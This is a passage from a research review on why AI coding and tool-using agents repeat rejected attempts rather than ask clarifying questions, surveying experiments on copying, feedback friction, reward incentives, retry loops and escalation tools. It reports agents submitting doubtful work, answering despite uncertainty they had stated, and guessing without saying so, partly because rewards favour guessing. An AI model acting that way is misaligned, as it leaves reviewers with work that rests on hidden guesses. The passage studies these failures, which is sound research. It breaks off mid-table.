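In the paper's next experiment, one model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, acted freely on 24 office tasks, with up to six steps each. The only thing that varied was how the harness handled failures.

| What the harness did after a failure | Tasks solved | Failed actions that exactly repeated an earlier failure | Runs that ended in a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded the call and the error, as usual | 42% | 31% | 29% |
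| The same, with an instruction not to repeat failed calls | 58% | 24% | 17% |
| Replaced the call with a short description of the error | 33% | 16% | 8% |
| Deleted the failed step | 33% | 80% | 67% |
| Kept the record but blocked the exact text of failed calls | 42% | 8% | 12% |
| Used both the description and the block | 33% | 7% | 4% |

Deleting the failed step made repetition far worse because it returned the transcript to its state before the attempt, and the model, which always chose the most likely next token, made the same call again. This result applies to models run without randomness. In Li and Li's experiments with proofs, each prompt got several independent tries, and a prompt that left out the failure did about as well as, or better than, any prompt that mentioned it. Deleting a failed attempt can therefore help if something else makes the next attempt different.

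Replacing the failed call with a description removes the failed text from the transcript. In the probability measurements, this removed 76% of the effect. A note that the first attempt had failed, with no diagnosis, worked at least as well, so the benefit came from removing the text. This is encouraging for an agent with a vague critic, because the harness can write such a note without knowing what was wrong.

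Blocking the text of a failed attempt prevents exact repeats but doesn't help the model find a better one. In the kilometre example, the model kept the bad call and added pieces of the error message as an extra argument. Such a block would also do little to stop a model from resubmitting a patch, since adding one space changes the text.

The remedies that clearly reduced repetition did not increase the number of tasks solved. The instruction raised that number from 10 to 14, but its effect on repetition was too uncertain to distinguish from zero, and the paper offers no firm explanation. Repetition was only one of this model's problems. In 18% of its actions, it wrote prose when it should have called a tool.

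### Whether larger models do the same

The six models had at most 1.7 billion parameters, a small fraction of the size of the models people use as coding agents. Within each family, the larger models copied less. A straight line through the six results reaches zero copying at about 38 billion parameters, but leaving out one model can move that point to anywhere from 20 to 79 billion. The paper advises against relying on this estimate.

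In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran a related experiment on larger models. They gave 11 models a problem together with a wrong solution from a strong open model, and told them to check that solution before writing their own. They chose problems that such models solve only some of the time. The table gives simple averages over four sets of competition mathematics problems.

| Model | Correct without a draft | Correct after reading one wrong draft |
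|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96% | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 86% | 83% |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B | 76% | 62% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61% | 47% |
| Qwen3-32B | 52% | 36% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51% | 18% |

The wrong draft lowered the open models' scores by 14 to 33 points, but lowered those of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro by only two or three. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, since GPT-OSS-120B lost about as much as a model with a quarter of its parameters. OpenAI and Google have since released newer models, which may be even less susceptible.

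Models usually did worse even when they were told that the draft was wrong and warned not to copy its answer. This resembles a vague rejection, because the model's context includes the failed work but no information about why it failed.

The drafts also influenced answers that weren't copies. Cheng and colleagues used the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. They represented each answer as a tree of arithmetic operations and counted the edits needed to turn one tree into another. Models' answers were closer in structure to a wrong draft when the models had read it than when they hadn't. An earlier attempt can therefore lead a model to make a similar mistake in different words, which a count of identical resubmissions would miss.

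Cheng and colleagues tried two kinds of remedy. First, they had the model rewrite or filter the draft before using it, which usually recovered part of the loss but at least doubled the computation. Second, they trained GPT-OSS-20B to start over whenever it found an error in a draft. On one set of problems, this training raised accuracy after a wrong draft from 17.5% to 40.6%, compared with 51.9% for the original model without a draft. On the other three sets, it added only two to seven points. The trained model also became worse at using correct drafts. An agent with the same training might discard a nearly finished patch because of one wrong separator.

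*FC-SWE* (Liufu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared retries with and without information about the first failure on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. When an agent using a four-billion-parameter model failed an issue, its second attempt succeeded 11.6% of the time with the failed patch and test results in the prompt, and 13.7% of the time without them. The test results were useful, but they did not make up for the harm of seeing the old patch.

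Liufu and colleagues reversed this with reinforcement learning in which the model tried again after each failed patch, with the patch and its test results in view. They rewarded each attempt only for its own result, so that a later success wouldn't reinforce the patch that had failed. After this training, informed retries succeeded 19.0% of the time and fresh ones 17.0%. Training can therefore remove the harm from earlier failures, at least when the feedback is detailed. Every retry in this training came with test results, so the experiment doesn't show whether an agent could learn to recover from a bare rejection.

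*Why Retrying Fails* claims a much larger effect on the same benchmark. A commercial coding agent, Verdent, solved 76.1% of the issues on the first attempt and 81.2% within three attempts. If each attempt had succeeded independently with a 76.1% chance, the agent would have solved 98.6% within three. The paper attributes the whole shortfall to failed attempts in the transcript. Assuming eight steps per attempt, it calculates that each step of a retry is 7.1 times as likely to go wrong as a step of a first attempt.

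The figure of 7.1 does not measure the transcript's effect, because a different explanation fits the two published percentages behind it equally well. If 18.8% of the issues were too hard for the agent and it had a 93.7% chance of solving each of the others on any attempt, it would solve 76.1% on the first attempt and 81.2% within three, without any influence from failed attempts. The paper includes an example of this problem, in which another agent solved 49.5% of its tasks within five attempts. Its retries all started fresh, yet independent attempts would be expected to solve 86.7%.

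### Keeping an answer after good feedback

*Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models use near-ideal feedback. A solver model answered a question, and a second model explained what was wrong without revealing the answer, for up to ten rounds. The second model had the correct answer and often a full solution. The solvers were three Llama models and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended thinking, all much older than today's models.

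Every solver stopped improving before reaching the accuracy it would have had if it had used all the feedback correctly. The best ones ended 15 to 25 points short on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and 3 to 8 points short on graduate-level science questions. Jiang and colleagues had a model classify the problems that Claude never solved. In 63% to 100% of them, depending on the subject and the version of Claude, the feedback was clear and accurate but Claude didn't act on it.

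Good feedback still helped. Llama 4 Maverick eventually solved 73% of the AIME problems when the feedback included explanations, and 47% when it was told only that its answer was wrong.

The clearest cases of wasted retries came from multiple-choice questions, where models often kept returning to the same one or two options after feedback had ruled them out. With four options, a solver that never repeated a rejected one would need at most four attempts. The models could have avoided these retries without help from anyone else.

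Jiang and colleagues forced the models to try something new by sampling 25 answers at a time, removing those the solver had already given, and picking one of the rest at random. This raised accuracy on several kinds of question, but it stayed below the target. Gradually making the model's output more random, without removing old answers, achieved little.

The term "feedback friction" describes this behaviour but doesn't explain it. In an early version of the paper, Jiang and colleagues found no significant correlation between a model's confidence in its first answer and its accuracy after feedback, so overconfidence doesn't seem to explain why models ignore criticism. They also found no consistent link with how familiar the topic was or how many steps the solution needed. Different models got stuck on different questions, so the questions alone can't be the cause.

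The finding may not apply when the agent lacks only a simple fact. Someone given a hint about a hard mathematics problem still has to do difficult work, but a coding agent told to "use semicolons" has almost nothing left to work out. In OptionWorld, where replies named the missing field, agents sent an acceptable follow-up every time, so an agent that asked about the separator would probably use the answer.

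### Holding on to a wrong belief

A model can also change its answer on every attempt and still test the same mistaken idea. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied this with a game that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. The player sees three numbers that obey a hidden rule, such as 2, 4, 6, and proposes other triples to find out whether they obey it too. Wason's rule was "any three numbers in increasing order". A player who suspects "even numbers that go up by two" might propose 8, 10, 12, hear "yes", and learn little. Proposing 1, 2, 3 would also get a "yes", which would show the player that the guess was wrong.

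People show confirmation bias when they mostly propose triples that fit their guess. Jhaveri and colleagues tested 11 model configurations for this bias, with up to 45 rounds per game. They divided the number of tests that contradicted the model's current guess by the number that fit it. The ratio ranged from 0.14 to 0.72, so every configuration proposed more tests that fit its guess than tests that contradicted it. The share of rules found ranged from 6% for Qwen3-8B without reasoning to 73% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

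Models with higher ratios tended to find more rules, but other abilities also matter. Qwen3-32B found 33% of the rules with its reasoning mode off and 41% with it on, even though its ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14.

The better evidence that the bias does harm comes from two prompt changes borrowed from research on people. The first had the model take a property of its last triple and propose a triple with the opposite property. The second had it look for two rules at once, the hidden rule and its complement. Across the six configurations that reasoned before answering, average success rose from 42% to 56%. For the five that did not, the first prompt raised average success from about 19% to 25%, and the second lowered it to 13%.

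It isn't obvious how this applies to a reviewer who rejects patches. An agent that wants its patch accepted submits what it thinks is right, so every submission fits its current guess. A rejection then shows that the reviewer's requirements are narrower than the agent supposed, but it is harder for the agent to work out what it got wrong. An agent that suspects the date format can read three rejections in a row as three wrong date formats and never doubt that dates are the problem. It would also see little reason to ask an open question, since it already has an answer in mind.

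One of Jhaveri and colleagues' experiments comes closer to that situation. Models worked on competition mathematics problems, were told only that a wrong answer was incorrect, and could try again up to five times. The researchers first trained Qwen3-8B on the moves it had made in the number game under the prompt about opposites. The trained model eventually solved 60% of the AIME 2025 problems, compared with 33% for the original, and 40% of a harder set, up from 30%. With the same training, Qwen3-32B improved by 7 points on AIME 2025 and 2 points on the harder set, which could be due to chance.

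These totals include problems the models solved on the first attempt, so some of the gain may not come from better retries. Still, practice at doubting guesses about numbers did help with mathematics. But the problems contained all the information needed to solve them, so the experiment doesn't show whether the trained model would detect a missing fact sooner.

### Running out of new candidates

Karim and Keon (2026), in *Explore or Confirm?*, found a simpler reason for going back to old attempts. They built a simulated laboratory in which an agent looks for the best of 160,000 protein variants, each a string of four letters. The agent gets 60 measurements over 15 rounds and then names its final choice. Each measurement has a small random error. The agent can measure a new variant or one it has already ordered. The laboratory rejects orders for the 93% of variants that don't work at all and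 prompts the agent for a replacement without explaining what was wrong.

The table compares five models against a simple scripted rule that tries small changes to its best variant so far. One set of variants is artificial, and the other uses real data on the protein GB1. The best possible score is 8.76.

| Agent | Re-tests, artificial data | Re-tests, GB1 | True value of final choice, GB1 |
|---|---|---|---|
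| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 92% | 1.12 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91% | 96% | 0.84 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75% | 63% | 4.78 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 19% | 6.36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 11% | 4.90 |
| Scripted rule | 24% | 1% | 6.09 |

Three of the five models spent most of their measurements on variants they had already tried. Random error justifies some re-testing, but it can't explain this much. When Karim and Keon removed the error, so that measuring a variant again could reveal nothing new, the same three models still spent between half and nearly all of their measurements on re-tests. Gemini 3.1 Pro instead re-tested too little on the artificial data, where it often chose a variant because of a single lucky reading.

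To find the cause, the researchers gave the three heavy re-testers different kinds of help. A table summarizing all earlier readings changed the share of re-tests by at most five percentage points, so the models weren't losing track of what they had done. A description of how the variants' values arise made just as little difference. But a list of ten promising, untried variants reduced re-testing sharply in all three.

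On GB1, Gemini 2.5 Flash had tested an average of only 3.9 different variants per run, and DeepSeek V3.1 only 2.4. With the list, the value of their final choices rose by more than three units. These models went back to old variants because they had run short of new ones worth trying.

This cause of repetition has been demonstrated in large models, but in a task that differs from the submit-and-reject loop. The agents returned to variants that the laboratory had accepted, whereas an agent that resubmits a patch returns to one that the reviewer has rejected. The tasks are similar in that unexplained refusals left the models without ideas, and a record of past attempts did not give them any. Similarly, in Ray and Goyal's text-adventure games, a list of permitted commands helped far more than details of the error. An agent could get such a list by asking the reviewer a question like "Which separators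 does the accounting program accept?"

### Which cause fits which behaviour

Copying is the best explanation for identical resubmissions by small models, because removing the failed text made these resubmissions less common. Larger models, such as Kimi K2.5 in ImpasseBench and Qwen3 Coder Flash in *Seq@K*, also often repeated themselves exactly, but for them copying is only a plausible explanation. A shortage of ideas would produce the same repeats, and nobody has tested whether either model would stop if the harness replaced the failed text with a note.

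Claude Haiku 4.5 was about as persistent as Kimi after losing its sandbox, but it mostly sent new calls, so copying whole calls can't explain its persistence. The tendency to make similar mistakes that Cheng and colleagues measured might explain it, as might a fixed belief that some command would eventually work. Distinguishing between these explanations would require an experiment that changes one factor at a time.

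Stopping repetition doesn't supply a missing fact either. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) studied Google's Gemma 4 models, which often get stuck when they list long sets such as the 88 constellations. Editing a few of the models' internal components reduced the loops from 46 to 12 in 384 new outputs. When the two larger models had room to write more, their remaining failures shifted toward endless self-correction, in which they kept returning to a fact they couldn't recall, sometimes for thousands of tokens. The study involved no critic and did not establish why this happens, but it shows that a model can keep trying to recall a fact instead of treating it as missing.

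The evidence supports only a conjecture about why agents fail to ask. Many of the failures in HiL-Bench began when an agent mistook a guess for a fact, which left it no reason to ask. But in those tests Claude sometimes recognized that it was stuck and submitted its work anyway. Copying and false beliefs don't explain that. A tendency to finish the task regardless would explain it, and models could acquire that tendency from training that rewards finished work.

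## How training goals, instructions and software discourage questions

Training that rewarded submitting may lead an agent to submit work it has reason to doubt. Reinforcement learning makes rewarded behaviour more likely, and coding agents are typically rewarded when the final patch passes a set of tests. The agent gets the same reward whether the patch passes by luck or because the agent found out what the reviewer wanted.

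*Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (Sin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an object hidden under one of four cups. An agent that has lifted two cups without finding the object can work out that it is under one of the other two. If the agent guesses between them, it is right half the time, and a correct guess earns the same reward as a correct answer checked by lifting a third cup. A careful search that ends in a wrong answer earns nothing.

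### When guessing earns more than asking

Suppose an agent trains on the export button task and has two turns left. It can use each turn to submit a patch or ask the reviewer a question. Three equally likely separators remain, and the agent earns a reward of 1 if a patch passes and 0 if none does. If it submits patches with two different separators, it has a two in three chance of success. If it asks first, it can submit only one patch, so its chances depend on whether the reply names the separator.

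| Chance that the reply names the separator | Question uses up a turn | Expected reward for two guesses | Expected reward for asking first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Yes | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| 40% | No | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| 100% | Yes | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 0% | Yes | 0.67 | 0.33 |

The first two rows differ only in whether a question uses up a turn, and that is enough to make guessing the better choice. If a question does use a turn, asking is better only if the reviewer names the separator more than half the time. A pass-or-fail reward therefore favours asking when the reviewer is reliable. But an agent with three turns left can try all three separators and is certain to succeed, so asking can't increase its reward. The reviewer would then have to check two patches on average, and the reward doesn't include that work.

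The last row describes training in which nobody answers the agent's questions. Each question halves the expected reward, so an agent that sometimes asks would learn to stop. If the harness has no tool for asking questions, the agent never asks any, and training can't teach it when a question is useful.

Many coding agents probably train under conditions like these. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) uses training tasks in which the agent sees a specification, but neither a reference solution nor the tests that grade the requested behaviour. Coding environments graded by programs commonly hide both. The paper's specifications also list the requirements that the tests check, so an agent that fails should look for a mistake in its own code. That habit wouldn't help when a reviewer has an unstated requirement. Such training may make agents less likely to ask people,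 but this is an inference from the incentives, since the paper doesn't measure how often agents ask questions.

### Experiments that change the reward

Sin and colleagues trained three small models that can read images, using a reward for the final answer. The models played games in which they had to look around before answering and had nobody to ask. After training, their average accuracy on new versions of the games and two unfamiliar benchmarks was 1.0 point lower with one standard training method, GRPO, and 5.1 points lower with another, PPO.

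The models already answered too soon before training, so the reward did not create the habit. At that point, 76% to 87% of their answers, depending on the model, came before the evidence was sufficient. After GRPO, the range was 73% to 89%, calculated from the team's counts. Lucky guesses may not be the main reason that training failed to help. GRPO learns by comparing several attempts at the same game, and at the end of training, 19% to 53% of these groups of attempts contained no success, which left nothing to compare.

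The team then rewarded each action according to the evidence the agent had at that point, so a premature answer scored badly even if it was right. Average accuracy rose by 17.1 points over the untrained models, and the share of premature answers fell to 44–46%. This reward also differs from the first in scoring every step instead of the whole game, and the models had to write down which answers were still possible before each action.

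*Not Every User Says It All* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes another problem with using a single reward for the whole task, in agents that talk to customers. The training method GRPO gives every turn in a conversation the same credit, so a question about a missing date earns as much as a repeat of a failed search. The team trained a two-billion-parameter model on booking tasks in which part of what the customer said was inaudible. The model completed 60.1% of the tasks when all turns got the same credit, and 76.8% when the team also compared turns from different attempts that had reached the same situation. Both versions wrote the same kind of notes about what was missing, so the gain came from how the training divided the credit. Better questions may not explain all of the gain, because the new method also changed the credit for searches and bookings.

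*Abstain-R1* (2026) provides the most direct evidence that rewards control how readily a model declines to answer. It trains a model to decline unanswerable questions and add a clarification, and varies the penalty for declining answerable ones. Without a penalty, the model was best at declining and clarifying when it should, but it also declined many questions it could have answered. A penalty of 1 point restored much of its accuracy on those questions. Training agents to ask fewer needless questions could therefore also suppress some useful ones, although the models in this experiment answered single questions and did not work as agents.

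### Tests that give no credit for asking

Developers compare their models on public benchmarks, so they have a reason to train for whatever the benchmarks reward. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) examines ten popular ones and finds that nine mark answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". One of the nine is SWE-bench, where a patch either passes the tests or fails.

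The paper proves that abstaining is never the best response under such marking. A guess with a 5% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.05, while "I don't know" and a request for clarification both score 0. The proof covers tests that score a single response. A question can raise the score on a benchmark such as HiL-Bench, which lets the agent ask, receive an answer and then submit.

The paper proposes stating a confidence threshold in the instructions and deducting points for mistakes. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses 9 points, a right one gains 1, and "I don't know" scores 0, so answering raises the expected score only if the model is more than 90% sure. A submit-and-reject loop usually has no such penalty, so an agent with attempts left loses nothing by submitting a patch it expects to fail.

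These results are about scores, and the paper reports no experiment showing that a model trained under one marking scheme guesses more than a model trained under another. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) makes the related point that when training problems are missing facts, a reward for the final answer doesn't specify what a good response would be. Its own reward ranks asking first, an answer that depends on a stated condition second, and abstaining third.

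More recently, *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that models often guess without saying so. The models received questions that left out what they referred to. Some responses asked for clarification, but of the 471 that attempted an answer, only 27 first stated an assumption or mentioned the missing context. Of the attempted answers, 52% were wrong. If coding agents do the same, reviewers have no sign that a patch rests on a guess about the separator, so nothing prompts them to volunteer the correct one.

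### Training on people's preferences

Chat models also learn from preference data, in which a person or a model compares two replies and marks the better one. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) speculate in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* that this method discourages questions. They suggest that because the person comparing normally sees only the next reply, a complete answer looks more useful than a question, even if it answers something the user didn't mean.

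In one remedy that has been tested, a simulated user answers the model's question, the model replies again, and the label depends on whether that final reply is what the user wanted. Among models that always asked a question first, this labelling raised answer scores by 4 to 6 points compared with a reward model trained on ordinary comparisons. This shows that the labels led to better questions, but not whether ordinary labels make models ask less often, because all of these models had to ask.

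Other models in the study could either ask or answer directly. Before preference training, they asked about 12%, 40% and 43% of the time, depending on the base model. After training with labels that took the rest of the conversation into account, all three asked about 56% to 61% of the time. Preference training with such labels can therefore make models ask more. The study didn't train these models on ordinary labels for comparison, so it doesn't test whether ordinary labels discourage questions.

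*Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, an earlier study by Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), comes closer to testing it. The team had models write the supporter's next message in emotional support conversations and checked whether the models asked clarifying questions where the real supporters did. They also trained a seven-billion-parameter model on preference data, saving ten versions along the way. The model agreed less with the humans on when to clarify as training went on, with a correlation of −0.78. In the preference data, 13.8% of the preferred responses contained a question, compared with 18.4% of the rejected ones.

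However, the model did not ask fewer clarifying questions with preference training. It asked them in 0.9% of its messages, compared with 0.5% without the training, a difference well within the margin of error. The human supporters asked them in only 3% of their messages, so the measure of agreement between the model and the humans depends on few cases. The result is evidence that preference training worsened the timing of the model's questions, but it comes from a 2023 model in a setting far from code review.

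### Instructions, and how often a coding agent stops to ask

Instructions can greatly change how many questions an agent asks, as the drop with Pu and colleagues' busy executive showed. A standing instruction to keep working without interrupting anyone would presumably also reduce questions, even on tasks where the user would gladly have answered them.

Instructions can make an agent ask more questions, but improving its choice of questions is harder. Shaikh and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to ask follow-up questions and to clarify when necessary. The share of its messages with a follow-up question rose from 11% to 42%, well above the human supporters' 28%, but its agreement with the supporters on when to clarify was still no better than chance. Sin and colleagues told the models in their games to answer only once the evidence identified the answer, but most answers still came too early.

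Not all developers try to reduce questions. Anthropic states in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) that it trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when tasks are ambiguous. The company analysed 500,000 interactive Claude Code sessions and found that the agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it.

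Anthropic also had Claude classify why the agent stopped and why people interrupted.

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why users interrupted it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | It was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
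| To request missing credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

In at least a quarter of its stops, the agent was asking for a clearer task or for access it lacked. But users most often interrupted the agent to supply or correct information, so it sometimes carried on without facts that its user had. Anthropic cautions that the agent may ask needless questions or ask at the wrong moments. It also says that product features such as Plan Mode, in which the agent proposes a plan before acting, may affect the figures. The categories don't separate stops that followed a rejection, and the data end in early 2026, before several newer models.

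### Loops without a limit

Sometimes the software resubmits automatically, without the model deciding to. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, wrote a program that searches the code of agent projects for loops with no effective limit. It flagged 74 loops in 6,549 GitHub projects, and the team confirmed 68 of them, in 47 projects, after reading the code. Three kinds made up 69.1% of the confirmed loops: 17 were retries after an error or rejection, 16 were repeated tool calls, and 14 were conversations between agents.

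One project, LiteRAG, prompts a model for a plan and then checks it. If the software can't read the plan, it discards the error and prompts the model again. If the plan fails the check, it also prompts the model again, with no limit on the number of attempts. An assistant published by NVIDIA comes even closer to giving a vague rejection. When the model returns nothing usable, the software adds the message "Respond with a real output" to the transcript and calls the model again. The model could reply with a question in plain text, and the software would accept that as output and end the loop. In LiteRAG, a question would only lead to another prompt, because it isn't a readable plan.

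The team examined the projects' code without running it, so the count shows where a loop could continue forever. It does not measure how often that happens or what models choose inside the loop. Confirmed cases appeared in only 0.7% of the projects. Most agent frameworks offer a limit on turns, which stops endless retries but can create the choice in the separator example, where asking a question uses up one of the agent's attempts.

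### Whether agents can tell that they need help

The main alternative to the incentive explanation is that agents submit guesses because they can't tell what they are missing. If so, their notes should be wrong about what is missing. If incentives are the cause, agents should sometimes note that the answer is unresolved and submit anyway.

Sin and colleagues had the untrained models list, before each action, the answers that were still possible. On turns where the evidence was insufficient and the model's own list contained several answers, the models still answered 3% to 68% of the time, depending on the model and the benchmark, so they sometimes failed to act on uncertainty they had stated. However, on the games used for training, their lists were exactly right on fewer than half of the turns.

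The new reward mainly fixed the first problem by making the models wait. When evidence was insufficient and their list still contained several answers, the trained models answered on at most 2.2% of turns. But some still misread what they saw, and their lists were not consistently more accurate over all turns. In a group of tabletop tasks, when a trained model had narrowed its list to one answer by the time it committed, that answer was wrong 43% of the time.

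Bao and colleagues' tests of booking agents support the rival explanation more strongly, because the small models they used did not lack willingness to ask. A prompt warning that the customer's replies might be incomplete made the agents ask five times as often after an inaudible passage, but their success rate changed by less than 2 points. The agents also marked as missing about half of the details they had already received. The team then went back to 150 points in conversations where the agent seemed to have lost a needed detail. One request to repeat the detail at that point recovered 41% of the loss, or 25% in the cases that passed a later check. Asking after every inaudible passage recovered 12%.

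Training that rewards well-aimed questions can help an agent find more gaps and waste fewer questions, as Trinh and colleagues found on tasks held back from training. This doesn't show why agents didn't ask before, since the same training could teach an agent to recognize gaps or make it more willing to mention them.

After a vague rejection, an agent can ask "What would make this acceptable?" without knowing which requirement it missed. Failure to recognize missing information therefore better explains why an agent doesn't ask a question at the start than why it submits a fourth patch without asking. This is also an inference, because none of these experiments compared the same agent before and after a series of rejections.

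## Getting agents to ask without retraining them

If training and harness design discourage questions, changing the harness alone might encourage them. Developers can give the agent a tool for asking, remind it to use the tool, make it ask after a set number of failures, or have a program work out whether a question is worthwhile. Researchers have tried all of these, but not with a critic that rejects work without giving a reason and can explain the rejection when asked.

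### A tool for requesting help

*Knowing When to Stop* tests coding agents on ImpasseBench, which gives them faults they can't fix alone. A second version of the test adds one tool, escalate_to_human, which the instructions tell agents to use for lasting problems with their working environment. Calling it ends the run and files a ticket that describes the fault, what the agent tried and what help it needs. Nobody replies, so this version tests whether agents ask for help, not what they do with it.

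Among blocked tasks where the agent had enough evidence to stop in both versions, the share of runs that exhausted the budget fell from 34.0% to 6.7%, and the average number of tool calls after it had that evidence fell from 38.9 to 17.5. Agents took about 7.5 steps to collect the evidence in either version, so the difference was in how they responded to the fault. They could already have stopped honestly by submitting their work as unverified, but many stopped only when they could ask for help. The tool and its instructions were added together, so either could be responsible.

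| Model | Cut off by the harness, without the tool | Cut off, with the tool | Runs with a ticket | Tickets with enough information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 0% | 90.8% | 87.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0% | 0% | 93.7% | 92.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 0.5% | 93.7% | 69.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 48.8% | 12.2% | 82.0% | 76.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.4% | 25.8% | 68.9% | 59.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 87.1% | 13.8% | 82.0% | 52.7% |
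| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 0.6% | 0.4% | 49.4% | 72.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 0.6% | 0% | 19.7% | 86.9% |

Qwen3-Coder 30B filed a ticket in only a fifth of its blocked runs. It seldom ran out of steps in either version because it usually submitted unverified work and stopped, and the tool did little to change this. Haiku and Kimi kept trying instead, so Qwen's behaviour is closer to that of an agent that sends a reviewer another patch.

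Agents used the tool to file tickets in about 88% of runs where they couldn't read the source code, but in only two of the 264 runs with a missing package. An agent without a package can still edit the code and look for a substitute instead of asking, and an agent with a rejected patch can always send another one. A tool for asking may therefore help less after a rejection than the overall result suggests.

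The tool made no clear difference when the task described a bug that didn't exist. Agents responded correctly in 10.7% of those runs without the tool and 11.5% with it, even though asking for help counted as correct. The instructions presented the tool as a remedy for faults in the environment, which may have discouraged agents from using it to question the task.

Some agents asked for help too soon. In one condition, the sandbox failed twice and then recovered, and ten of 816 runs ended in a request for help with no patch. Nine of these were GPT-5.6 Terra runs, all among the 15 where the file editor was the first tool to fail. Terra didn't give up in any of the 87 runs where a shell command failed first. In 14 other runs, Terra and Kimi continued after an editor failure. All 14 produced a patch, and eight of the patches passed the tests.

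A ticket also has to be useful to the person who receives it. GPT-5.6 Terra, judging from only the task and the ticket, rated 74.1% of tickets as giving enough information to act on. Nearly all the tickets identified the fault and the help needed, but 35.7% left out part of the agent's progress, such as what it had already fixed or tested. No humans checked these ratings. The omission would matter most when the agent asks someone new to the work. Unlike a reviewer, a colleague in accounts hasn't seen the rejected patches, so a question to that colleague should mention the formats the agent has tried.

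### Reminding the agent that it is stuck

Because Qwen3-Coder 30B rarely used the tool, the researchers added a monitor to its harness, a set of fixed rules that compares the agent's actions with their results. For example, the agent might fail to edit a file, find that it belongs to the system administrator, and then fail to change its permissions. The monitor then adds a message that lists these three events and prompts the agent to consider what work is still possible. It also supplies a ticket already filled in with the error messages and attempted fixes. The agent can ignore both the message and the ticket.

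They tested the monitor on 102 tasks from SWE-bench Verified with five kinds of fault. This time, when the agent asked for help, a script repaired the fault and the agent continued with its remaining steps. The monitor raised the share of runs in which the agent asked for help from 16.3% to 42.5%, and the share of tasks solved after a repair from 7.6% to 21.8%. The agent solved none of these tasks without a repair.

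Most of the gain came from faults that left clear evidence. When the agent couldn't write to the source files, it requested help in 79 of 102 runs with the monitor and in four without it, and solved 43 tasks with the monitor and two without it. When the sandbox disappeared, the monitor sent no reminders, because repeated connection errors can come from either a lasting or a temporary failure. The number of requests was then about the same with the monitor (59) as without it (62).

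A series of bare rejections resembles the lost sandbox because it shows that something is wrong but not what. A harness could still count the rejections and, after the second or third, remind the agent that it may ask the reviewer. That reminder might be less effective than the ones in this experiment, which were more specific because they included a diagnosis and a half-written ticket.

On tasks without a fault, the agent solved 50.3% without the monitor and 49.0% with it. The monitor sent no messages in those runs, so the difference is probably due to chance.

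### Asking after a set number of failures

A harness can also decide when to ask for help. In *Requesting Expert Reasoning*, a Minecraft agent has to gather materials and craft tools. The harness counts a failure whenever part of the task takes too many steps, and it brings in a human expert after more than three failures in a row.

Many of this agent's attempts failed because it didn't know certain facts. For example, it tried to mine stone with its bare hands, although the game requires a pickaxe, and trying again can't fix that. The failures were timeouts, not rejections by a critic, but as with a vague rejection, the agent learned only that its attempt hadn't succeeded.

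Ten people with Minecraft experience acted as experts. In one version, the expert read the agent's log and wrote advice. In another, a separate language model questioned the expert and turned the answers into a plan. The researchers had trained that model to seek information on general knowledge questions, but they did not train it or the agent on Minecraft for this purpose.

| Kind of help | Hard tasks completed | Expert's time per hard task |
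|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 0 seconds |
| Advice from an expert who reads the log | 68% | 310 seconds |
| Answers to a 32-billion-parameter model's questions | 82% | 79 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from having expert help of any kind, but questions saved about three quarters of the expert's time, probably because the expert didn't have to find the problem in a long log. A specific question about a patch might save a reviewer time in the same way.

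The researchers then varied the number of failures allowed on two tasks. The agent always succeeded on the wooden sword, a medium task, with limits of up to five, but its success on the stone pickaxe, a hard task, dropped sharply with any limit above three. Raising the limit from one to three on the pickaxe task cut the expert's share of the total time from nearly 30% to about 10%. At higher limits, the expert's time levelled off at 50 to 60 seconds.

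A limit of three was a good compromise for these tasks, but the difference between the sword and pickaxe tasks suggests that no single limit suits every task. The researchers attribute the drop on the pickaxe task to agents getting into situations they couldn't escape. A rejected patch usually doesn't trap an agent this way, so waiting to ask is safer in a code review, but a reviewer still has to check every extra patch.

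### When the answer is only a second opinion

Asking more questions helps only if the answers are good. *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* tests this with Caddie, a method that trains a critic to advise an agent without changing the agent's model. In training, the agent pauses at a randomly chosen step in a task, and the critic writes 16 different pieces of advice. The agent continues from that step with each piece, and the critic earns a reward for advice that leads to a correct final result.

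After training, the agent can call the critic up to three times per task. The call contains no question, and the critic sees the agent's history but not the solution.

The table shows success rates on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require facts from several passages. The agent searched 20 passages supplied with each question. The two untrained critics had only instructions on how to give advice.

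| Agent | No critic | Untrained Qwen3-4B critic | Untrained Kimi K3 critic | Trained Qwen3-4B critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
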